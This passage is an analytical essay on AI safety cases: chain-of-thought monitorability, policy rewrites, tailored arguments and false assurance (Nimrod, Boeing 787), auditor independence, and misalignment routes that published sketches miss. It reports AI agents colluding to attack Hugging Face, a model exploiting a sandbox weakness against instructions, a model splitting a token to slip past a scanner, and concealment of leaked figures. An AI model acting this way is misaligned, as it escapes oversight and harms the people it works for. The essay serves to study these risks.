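OpenAI has not abandoned the chain of thought either. It is investigating why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning and whether the change can be reversed in later models. Under its September guidelines, according to The Indian Express, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during training, so that the model does not learn to disguise it.

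Under the test for hardening, it would be too harsh to count research on keeping chains of thought readable as continuing to serve a weakened format, because developers partly control whether the assumption holds. Finding a weakness is a reason to repair it, and this research could be such a repair. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its architecture, looped Transformers. They feared that other companies would extend it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for chain-of-thought monitorability. Such a standard would restrict how companies build models in order to keep one safety argument available. Restricting architecture might not be enough, however, because OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural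 changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

One way to tell whether researchers are repairing an argument format or becoming fixed on it is whether they have said in advance what would make them give it up. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* does fairly well on this test, because it links to prediction markets on its assumptions and invites criticism of the reasoning behind its priorities. OpenAI says in a system card that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card does not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has reached it.

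Pachocki seems to expect the chain of thought to become less useful. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, he predicted that the main current methods of checking alignment would degrade further. He proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The critique *Astra is hard to monitor* called it very likely that, within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring would no longer be able to do its present job.

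Others are testing the assumption directly. The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. Another, Goodfire, studies models' internals. If Apollo finds against the claim and OpenAI keeps relying on it, that would be much clearer evidence of hardening than anything so far.

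By this test, chain-of-thought monitoring does not appear to have become a fixed research target at OpenAI. But the evidence is mostly the company's account of its own plans, and Astra was released only three months ago. Nobody has counted how many researchers elsewhere still work on projects that assume a readable chain of thought, or how many of those projects would end if the assumption failed.

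The risk could grow if monitorability becomes a formal requirement, as OpenAI has proposed for the first shared capability threshold. Companies would then have a strong reason to improve their monitorability scores, which can be misleading. For example, a monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra scored higher because it hid them in more conspicuous places. OpenAI says Astra had no less intention to hide the violation.

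### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Company policies can have the opposite problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. *All the lab's AI safety plans* records that in 2025 the policy called for an affirmative case on misalignment. In February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The risk reports set out evidence of danger but don't have to conclude that a system is safe. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

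Anthropic also phrases several newer aims as goals. For instance, it plans to check a sample of the data and rewards that shape its released models against Claude's Constitution, its document on how those models should behave, and to describe this process in its risk reports. It says it will work to extend the checks to models used only inside the company, but its immediate goal covers only its main models.

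A format that a company can rewrite within a year is unlikely to constrain researchers for long, but it is also a poor basis for planning. A scientist who began a three-year project in 2025 to supply evidence for an affirmative case could not be sure that anyone would need the evidence when the project ended. Researchers who expect more rewrites may ignore company policies when choosing their work. That would make the format less likely to become a fixed research target, but it would also make safety cases less useful for coordinating the field.

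The reason for a change therefore matters as much as how often changes happen. Abandoning an argument because a new model has undermined its central assumption is a response to evidence, whereas weakening a requirement because a competitor might get ahead does not resolve the scientific question. If Semafor's account is right, at least the change to the pause pledge was made because of competition. A company may still have a reasonable argument for such a change, for instance that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead, but the change does not show that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

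### Who writes the format

A law would be harder for a company to change, but companies are also helping to draft laws. In October 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had given US lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system going beyond human control.

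The bill's list of causes could influence research even though the bill does not prescribe a safety-case format. A company would have reason to fund research on the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because evidence about them could determine whether it may release a model. Other dangers would not threaten a release in the same way. For example, if an AI system made an unintentional error in a software update and caused an outage as costly as CrowdStrike's, the damage would exceed $1 billion, but the cause would probably not be on the list.

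Critics worry that developers are setting the terms of their own oversight. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said the companies were promising to create their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluation organisation that has tested systems from several of these companies, so he knows the arrangement well but has a stake in it. Anthropic's bill partly answers his criticism, since it would give the government power to block a model and make outside evaluation mandatory.

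Goal-setting regulation also relies on the developer to write the safety case, because the developer knows the system best. The regulator stays independent by setting the goal and deciding whether the argument meets it. Developers now want a larger part in those decisions too. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Whoever writes those definitions will strongly influence which experiments seem worth running. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi.

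OpenAI's proposed measure for capability thresholds shows why outsiders should help choose the standards. Pachocki wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the scores are not directly comparable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them on its internal code. An independent body could at least require every developer to use a common test set that none of them had trained on, and replace the set when it stopped being informative.

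## Arguments shaped to pass review

Even with good standards of evidence, the developer decides which claims to make, which tests to run and when to stop looking. Tailoring means making these choices to pass review rather than to best assess whether the system is safe, and it can happen even when every statement in the safety case is true.

Suppose a company wants approval to let an AI agent write code for its internal research, and the most serious danger is that the agent will slip subtle flaws into that code. The company could choose an easy claim, such as that the agent cannot copy itself to an outside server, and say little about flawed code. It could choose a test that the agent will probably pass, such as a search for crude flaws that an existing monitor already catches. It could stop testing once it has some support, such as fifty clean runs, without trying harder conditions. Or it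 could narrow the stated use by assuming that an engineer reads every change, when engineers approve most changes unread.

Each of these choices can also be legitimate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats scope as one of the four components of any safety case, and its sample case would expire once the model improved beyond a stated margin. A company that actually makes engineers read the agent's code has made the agent safer, and the restriction is tailoring only if the company doesn't enforce it.

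Tailoring a safety case differs from fraud, which involves a false statement or deliberate concealment. Honest advocates are also one-sided, but they are open about it and answer the strongest objection, and in court the other side has its own lawyer. Hardening takes time, whereas a developer can tailor a safety case the first time anyone uses an argument format.

Motives are hard to observe, since an engineer who picks an easy test may sincerely believe it is the right one. Outsiders can usually check only whether a more relevant test was available and whether the developer gave a good reason for not running it.

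### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic system covered that part of the fuselage, according to *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), explains how the aircraft's safety case went wrong, and is reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

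The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some in both categories, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the job properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

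The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the work and signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. It then assessed the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off BAE's work, without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flight, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that he described the work as "archaeological", meaning that people dug up old design documents instead of doing fresh analysis.

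Engineers use the term "paper safety" for the result of shaping arguments to pass review. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a similar "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

Only part of the Nimrod case was tailoring. The closest match is the search for documents to support a conclusion that everyone involved already held. BAE's concealment was worse than tailoring, and QinetiQ's failure to read the reports was neglect. Besides the safety case, Haddon-Cave blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, including a target to reduce costs by 20% in five years. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but bring them in-house, make them more focused and rename them "Risk Cases".

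### Assurance without information

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued since at least 2011 that poor workmanship is not the only cause of the problem. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists her criticisms, starting with confirmation bias, in which people who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour. According to a message by the safety researcher Andrew Rae, quoted in the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014), she has also suggested that regulators who read such an argument adopt its writers' mindset when they should act as adversaries.

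Researchers who favour safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

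It is less clear that other methods do better. Replying to Rae, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the people who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer from it "in spades". In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* on the System Safety Mailing List, a contributor reported knowing of companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and seeing no systematic bias among safety-case assessors.

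Civil aviation may suffer from this problem after all, which would answer Ladkin. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied safety work that gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. They distinguish assessment (finding out how safe a system is) from assurance (demonstrating its safety to others). Regulators typically assume that an activity able to demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander looked for cases where this assumption failed in the events before four well-documented accidents or series of accidents.

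The lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 overheated on two aircraft in January 2013. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had short-circuited a battery cell by driving a nail through it, and concluded that the damage would not spread to other cells or start a fire. It documented only one such test, on a development unit and below the battery's maximum operating temperature. The contractor Thales based its analysis on GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing relied on that analysis. Reviewers at Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration then missed the weak assumption. In the final assessment, a cell was expected to vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, yet both incidents happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. Regulators had certified the batteries against numerical targets rather than a safety case, so this kind of false confidence can also arise under other forms of review.

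Another of their examples shows how people can explain away a bad result. Before the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check that cement had sealed the well. The pressure rose again each time, which indicated a leak. The crew attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect" and repeated the test through a different pipe. They accepted the steady reading there as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

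Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it gives a favourable result "double dipping", and it can mislead reviewers. Suppose a safe system always passes a test and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A reviewer who initially sees a 10% chance that the system is unsafe should lower it to 2.2% after one pass. But if the developer may run the test up to five times and report only a pass, an unsafe system will produce that pass 67% of the time. The reviewer should then lower the estimate only to 7.0%, but can't know this without being told about the failed runs.

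A danger can also disappear from a document when its authors narrow the subject. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and industry representatives warned officials about electrocutions during similar work in New Zealand. After a series of workshops, the officials' final risk register left out workplace safety. Officials strongly believed that state regulators would deal with it. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil insulation with metal staples.

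Rae and Alexander assumed that people had acted reasonably given what they believed, so in their account false assurance doesn't require bad faith. They tentatively suggest that it becomes more likely when people strongly believe in advance that a system is safe, or when an analysis is considered successful if it finds no problems. They chose major accidents because investigators had examined them in depth, so the study cannot show how often safety work fails this way.

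One of the accidents also supports the use of safety cases. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and managers required engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous. The engineers could not, and the shuttle broke up on its return. A properly run safety case reverses that burden, because reviewers assume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Asking people to argue for safety may bias their search for evidence, but it also means missing evidence counts against approval.

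### Greenblatt's two claims

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because it puts them in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He also objects that some tests would count in a safety case if they showed safety, but would change nothing if they showed danger.

Greenblatt's first claim is about psychology and is close to Leveson's. The second would hold even if every researcher were unbiased. Suppose a company will release a model regardless of how it does on a sabotage test. A clean result goes into the safety case, and a bad one leads to an extra paragraph about monitoring. Even an excellent test cannot reduce the risk from that release, though it could still do good if the company published the bad result and others acted on it. Companies also sometimes change their plans, as OpenAI did when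 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results. The second claim therefore covers more tests the more firmly a company has already decided to release.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog disputed the first claim. The reader doubted that the framing would much affect what researchers write, and thought calling the document a risk report would not make them discuss extreme dangers more than they already do.

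The UK's Military Aviation Authority has kept the term "safety case" despite Haddon-Cave's advice to drop it. Its manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, instead devotes a chapter to common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as an example. That chapter probably does more to warn engineers than a new name would have.

But Greenblatt is criticising the task as well as the name. Someone writing a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough or admit to having no case, whereas a risk report can end with an unfavourable estimate. Feakins and colleagues see this criticism as a version of the old complaint about paper safety, and reply that a good safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They are right about how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt is predicting what researchers will do in practice.

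To help settle the matter, someone could give two groups of researchers the same test results and ask one to argue that the model is safe enough and the other to estimate the risk. They could then compare which dangers each group mentions and which further tests it requests. The comparison of requested tests matters most for the research agenda.

### When contrary evidence has no buyer

On the Deepwater Horizon, a team was standing by to run a further check of the cement. The managers followed a generic decision tree, relied on the pressure tests alone and sent the team back to shore. During Columbia's last flight, engineers estimating the damage asked for images from outside sources to reduce their uncertainty, but nobody forwarded the request. In both cases, people could have looked for evidence against the prevailing view, but those in charge did not ask for it.

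A research agenda could be distorted in the same way. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is unsafe, and can pay researchers to develop one of two tests. A safe model would pass either test. An unsafe model would fail the weak test 5% of the time and the strong test 80% of the time.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model fails | 1% | 16% |
| Chance that it is unsafe if it passes | 19.2% | 4.8% |

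A manager who mainly wants approval will prefer the weak test, which the model is almost certain to pass, while one who wants to know whether the model is safe will prefer the strong test.

The reviewer can change the first manager's choice. Suppose the reviewer asks how often an unsafe model would pass the test, and refuses approval unless the remaining chance of danger is below 10%. A pass on the weak test is then not enough for approval, so the company has to pay for the strong test. Safety-case requirements can therefore reduce or increase the demand for research that might refute the case, depending on whether reviewers reward favourable results or tests the model could have failed.

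The alignment research most at risk is the work most likely to produce bad news before a release. It includes training models to evade a monitor, searching for inputs that make a well-behaved model misbehave, and measuring how often models recognise a test. Organisations that don't sell models already want some of this work done. UK AISI, for example, calls in its debate sketch for researchers to train models that hide their abilities during training. The risk is greater for work that only a company's own staff can do, because it requires unreleased models or details of how the company trained them.

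The claim that distorted documents lead to a distorted research agenda is still an inference. The accident investigations found that managers declined a particular test or image, but not that they cancelled a line of research, and nobody has shown that an AI company dropped a project because it threatened a safety case. Such a decision would be hard to see from outside because companies don't usually announce the experiments they chose not to run.

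### Defeaters and adversarial review

The easiest remedy is to make authors list the defeaters of their argument. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for something similar. Its guidance says a safety case should be "balanced", which means explaining potential weaknesses openly, for instance in the summary, and identifying areas of uncertainty as well as strengths. Authors should also list unresolved issues, with a timescale for resolving each. The guidance encourages inspectors to read *The Nimrod Review*.

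A list of defeaters helps only if someone is responsible for investigating each one and an unanswered one can hold up approval. BAE had listed hazard H73, which probably destroyed the Nimrod, but nobody assessed it properly, and the project team later labelled it tolerable. Authors can also tailor the list by including objections they know how to answer.

Adversarial review addresses that weakness by having people who gain nothing from approval look for objections. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case shows that this can work but is slow.

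Adding more reviewers helps less if each relies on the last. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and work independently, there is a 12.5% chance that all three will miss it. If the second and third trust the first, that chance is 50%. The Boeing 787's battery had several layers of review, but each started from the assurances of those below it. Reviewers therefore need to work from the raw evidence, including failed runs, and need enough time to repeat some of the analysis.

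### The opposing risk case

A reviewer can criticise a safety case without making the best argument that the system is dangerous. The risk case that Clymer and colleagues suggested would supply that argument, but Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities have already rejected risk cases.

That objection is weaker than it looks, because "risk case" has more than one meaning. Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" was a reformed safety case under a new name. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for it, which include being succinct, proportionate and "document-lite". Rae and Alexander agreed with him that language and intent matter, but thought he had ignored the complication and confusion of renaming an established practice. That is a good reason not to replace safety cases, but it has little bearing on Clymer and colleagues' proposal to add a second document written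 by a separate team.

A separate risk case has its own problems. The team writing it needs the same access to the model as the developer's staff, and it can also tailor its argument, for example by choosing alarming scenarios over likely ones. Reviewers must also judge between two technical arguments, which takes more expertise than checking one. But an opposing team would need evidence of danger, so it would have a use for the strong test that a manager seeking approval would rather avoid. Of the remedies here, a separate risk case does the most to create demand for research that could count against a safety case.

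### Who chooses and pays the auditors

QinetiQ's failure shows the risk of relying on outside advisers. It was nominally independent, but its customer was the project team, which had assumed the aircraft was safe and wanted the work completed. An adviser in that position has little to gain from questioning that assumption. The same problem arises when a company hires an AI auditor and can choose a more agreeable one next time.

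In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. By November OpenAI had signed agreements with its four outside assessors. Evaluators inside a company could counter some forms of tailoring much better than an auditor who sees only the finished document. They might learn that a reported pass followed four failed runs, or ask why staff had dropped a harder test. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a company that selects its evaluators and controls their access can also decline to renew an evaluator who raises awkward questions. Conrad Stosz has made a similar complaint, that companies are choosing their own evaluators.

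State legislation on audits, such as Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, raises the same questions about who chooses and pays the auditor. A legislature can require an audit and still let the developer do both. Protection would be stronger if a public body assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on all developers, because no company could then reward a lenient auditor with more work. Auditors would also need the right to see unfavourable results and to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

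Paying auditors differently would not guarantee that they do the work. QinetiQ could have read BAE's reports before it signed. A regulator could guard against skipped work by checking a sample of audits itself, and by asking each auditor to state which tests it repeated and what result would have made it refuse approval.

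## Routes to misalignment that no safety-case sketch addresses

An auditor can check every test in a safety case and still miss a danger its writers left out. Researchers who choose their problems from published sketches may miss it too. A coverage gap is a misalignment route that no published safety case or sketch addresses.

A route to misalignment can go unaddressed in three ways. It may be unmentioned, with no claim or assumption about it in any sketch. It may be named as a hole, where a writer says the argument needs an answer to it that nobody has yet. Or it may be assumed away, where the argument works only if misalignment can't arise by that route and the writer takes this for granted.

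Exploration hacking is an identified gap in the debate sketch. DeepMind's scheming case leaves out some routes because it claims that a misaligned model needs great stealth to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes this claim with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty code sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes in 2012 and lost over $460 million without any concealment. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but their other example, the CrowdStrike outage, is above it.

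A route to misalignment is fully neglected only if no safety-case sketch mentions it. Funders can advertise a gap that a sketch names, and reviewers can attack an assumption it makes, as DeepMind's reviewers did, but neither can respond to a route that is never mentioned. Researchers may still work on such a route, because people also choose topics for reasons unrelated to safety cases.

### What the published sketches cover

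The organiser of the January 2026 email survey also compiled a list of nine sketches and warned that it was probably incomplete. Two concern people misusing a model, one concerns control protocols, and six concern misalignment: the debate sketch, DeepMind's case, a sketch led by Apollo Research on scheming, one by Meridian Impact on models that manipulate a company's staff, and two documents from Anthropic on sabotage by models it uses internally, one of them a pilot risk report.

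Three more arguments appeared in 2026. Feakins and colleagues presented a short example case with two hazards. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Joshua Clymer outlined a deference argument in his reply to the survey.

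| Sketch | Top claim | Route it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A research agent in an offline data centre will not cause unacceptable outcomes | Sabotage through wrong answers | A few errors cannot do great harm |
| Apollo's scheming sketch | A model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming | Scheming | Tests reveal abilities that a model has reason to hide |
| Meridian's manipulation sketch | A model used inside a company will not do harm by manipulating staff | Manipulation of employees | The danger comes from a model that sets out to manipulate |
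| Anthropic's component sketches | A model used inside a company will not sabotage it | Sabotage | A model's internals or training incentives reveal its aims |
| Anthropic's pilot risk report | None required; it assesses the risk of sabotage | Several forms of sabotage | The routes it lists include the main ones |
| DeepMind's case | Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Scheming | Severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness |
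| Two-hazard example | A frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact | Deceptive alignment, alongside weapons capabilities | Two hazards are enough for an illustration |
| RobotCorp | A coding agent is safe enough to write product code | Scheming | Oversight catches bad code in time |
| Clymer's deference outline | People can safely defer to a superintelligent system | A model that fakes good behaviour or that someone has hijacked | Each AI system judges its successor correctly |

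Nearly all of these nine sketches are about a single system that deceives or sabotages. Because they overlap so much, they cover far fewer dangers than nine sketches of independently chosen dangers would. Companies may have private safety cases that cover more.

In the two-hazard example, the top claim rules out catastrophic impact of any kind, but the argument beneath it covers only two kinds. Feakins and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and say it is currently unclear which hazards a developer should identify and who should decide. A developer who copied the structure would need to add a claim that the list of hazards was complete.

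### Coordination among many agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that the agents pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

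Google DeepMind has described risks that arise from many agents acting together, although the external reviewers found that its safety framework does not cover them. Researchers working on control arguments have also considered whether a model might collude with the AI system that monitors it. But assessing one system at a time means assuming that the conclusion still holds when hundreds of copies run at once, so the sketches in the table mostly rule out this route by assumption.

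The earlier illustration from the debate sketch shows why that matters. An agent commits about ten bad actions before the developers reset the data centre, which looks fairly safe if effective sabotage needs a hundred. But 700 such agents would commit about 7,000 between them, and if they could combine these actions, they would easily reach a hundred. To do that they would need a way to communicate, and the agents in July found one.

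Since then OpenAI has begun to test this assumption. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says that teams of its strongest models continually try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests provide evidence about containment but do not explain why the agents cooperated, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective". The agent first tried to delay, then others apparently convinced it to run an experiment that would make it fail individually. A safety case based on testing agents one at a time could not explain such behaviour.

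The evidence on this incident is limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been hacking through other systems for two months, but that OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period in less depth and calls the episode the "first known case" of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

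### Failures that appear only over long runs

The same month, OpenAI described failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission.

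In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI concluded that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A test that grades each action separately would miss such a sequence.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation based on controlled experiments with agents doing legitimate, solvable tasks. The agents did substantial damage outside their task only when they had lost track of what they were forbidden to do and an unsafe action was available. This combination consistently led to loss of control across different models and kinds of work. OpenAI similarly found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned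 for longer.

If this explanation is right, two sensible tests could both miss the problem. A short test full of temptations would end before the agent forgot its limits, and a long test without temptations would give it no reason to break them. The agent could pass both, and the developer could then cite the results in a safety case.

The debate sketch requires the system's error rate to stay steady during deployment, and UK AISI lists ways of using continued training to achieve this among its open problems. But the sketch counts errors one decision at a time, so it is unclear whether five steps that each look innocent but together defeat a scanner should count as five errors, one or none.

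OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company found the problem through limited, monitored use, without needing a safety-case sketch. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how well the remedy works.

### A rare fault that spreads between copies

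Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding the fault in Clymer's example, in which one copy of a model turns hostile and persuades the others. Suppose this fault appears once in a million runs. A developer who tests 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but ten million runs after deployment would produce about ten hostile copies. Monitors may well contain them if each copy acts alone, but if one copy can convert the rest, the measured average error rate is a poor guide to what will happen.

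The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect evidence that such persuasion is possible. One agent gave way to the group. METR's team also used an AI system to analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this system was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. So one model's reasoning can influence another that reads it later, even when the second model's job is to investigate the first. Neither case shows a rare hostile copy converting a well-behaved population.

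None of the sketches in the table makes a claim about this kind of spread. The closest is a line in Clymer's own deference outline, which requires that nobody has hijacked the first AI system. A persuasive copy could count as a hijacker, but the line does not mention copies or spread. The sketches therefore do not list this route as a subject for research, although Clymer has described it publicly and proposed a remedy.

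### Alignment research that is honest but wrong

An AI system might design a training method, sincerely tell its developers that the method works, and be mistaken. The next model could then come out misaligned without any deception. In its research agenda, UK AISI acknowledges this gap. It says that honesty may be necessary for trusting automated alignment research but is not sufficient, and that it wants to develop safety-case sketches for such research.

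Debate would help with some honest mistakes, because it rewards correctness rather than sincerity. If an opponent can point out the error and the human judge can follow the explanation, the mistaken system loses. This protection fails when the judge makes the same mistake. UK AISI lists systematic human error as an open problem and is looking for protocols that would work without anyone knowing in advance which questions people get wrong.

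Clymer's deference outline depends even more on the absence of honest mistakes. Developers first test an AI system on some tasks and argue that its good behaviour will carry over to a wider set. The system then helps build a successor and vouches for it, and each successor vouches for the next until one is superintelligent. Clymer thinks an argument like this could justify more than 90% confidence, though he says caution would call for more.

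If errors are independent, each judgement must be right about 99% of the time for a 90% chance that all ten handovers are judged correctly. At 95% each, that chance is only 60%. The outline also suggests defining the tasks on which people should trust a system as those on which the system says they should. That makes each system competent, by definition, to judge its successor. People could then wrongly trust a system that is dishonest or sincerely overestimates itself, and only the initial tests and the theory of how behaviour carries over could prevent this.

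### Losing influence without a deceptive system

People could also lose control even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asks. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, argues that competition would push people to hand over more and more authority even if researchers had solved alignment, because each step works better locally. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. According to Business Today, OpenAI has also warned that people may lose practical control over how AI develops as AI does more of the research.

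Suppose every large bank lets an AI system decide on loans. Each bank can truthfully say in a safety case that its staff may overrule the system. After ten years, few of the staff still know how to judge a loan, and no single bank can afford to go back to having staff decide. Every safety case was sound when it was written, but none covered the banks as a group.

The sketches don't mention this route, which is reasonable because a developer cannot answer for how a whole economy uses AI. Strictly speaking, it may not be a misalignment route, since that term refers to systems that pursue unintended aims, and the banks' systems follow their instructions. The problem is gradual disempowerment, which commenters already discussed under Dai's post. But research on it has almost no fit with any of these sketches, like research on the uncovered route in the earlier three-route model, so a funder who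 wanted such work would have to choose it on other grounds.

### Why gaps can be correlated

Even when researchers fill a gap, they may add less safety than it seems. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this depends on the protections failing at different times. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

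Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a modest shared weakness can make total failure much more likely. Suppose three protections each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from one condition that defeats all three. All three then fail together just over 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth protection with the same weakness would leave the chance of total failure at about 5%.

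Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as early deception, collusion between AI systems and sudden jumps in capability. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation, which all fit easily into current training, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to models generalising dangerously from their alignment training. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect this approach to reduce performance considerably.

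Debate did better when combined with representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns associated with a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a deceptive model but is vulnerable to two debaters colluding. Representation engineering has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so together the two would cover most of the conditions, though not dangerous generalisation.

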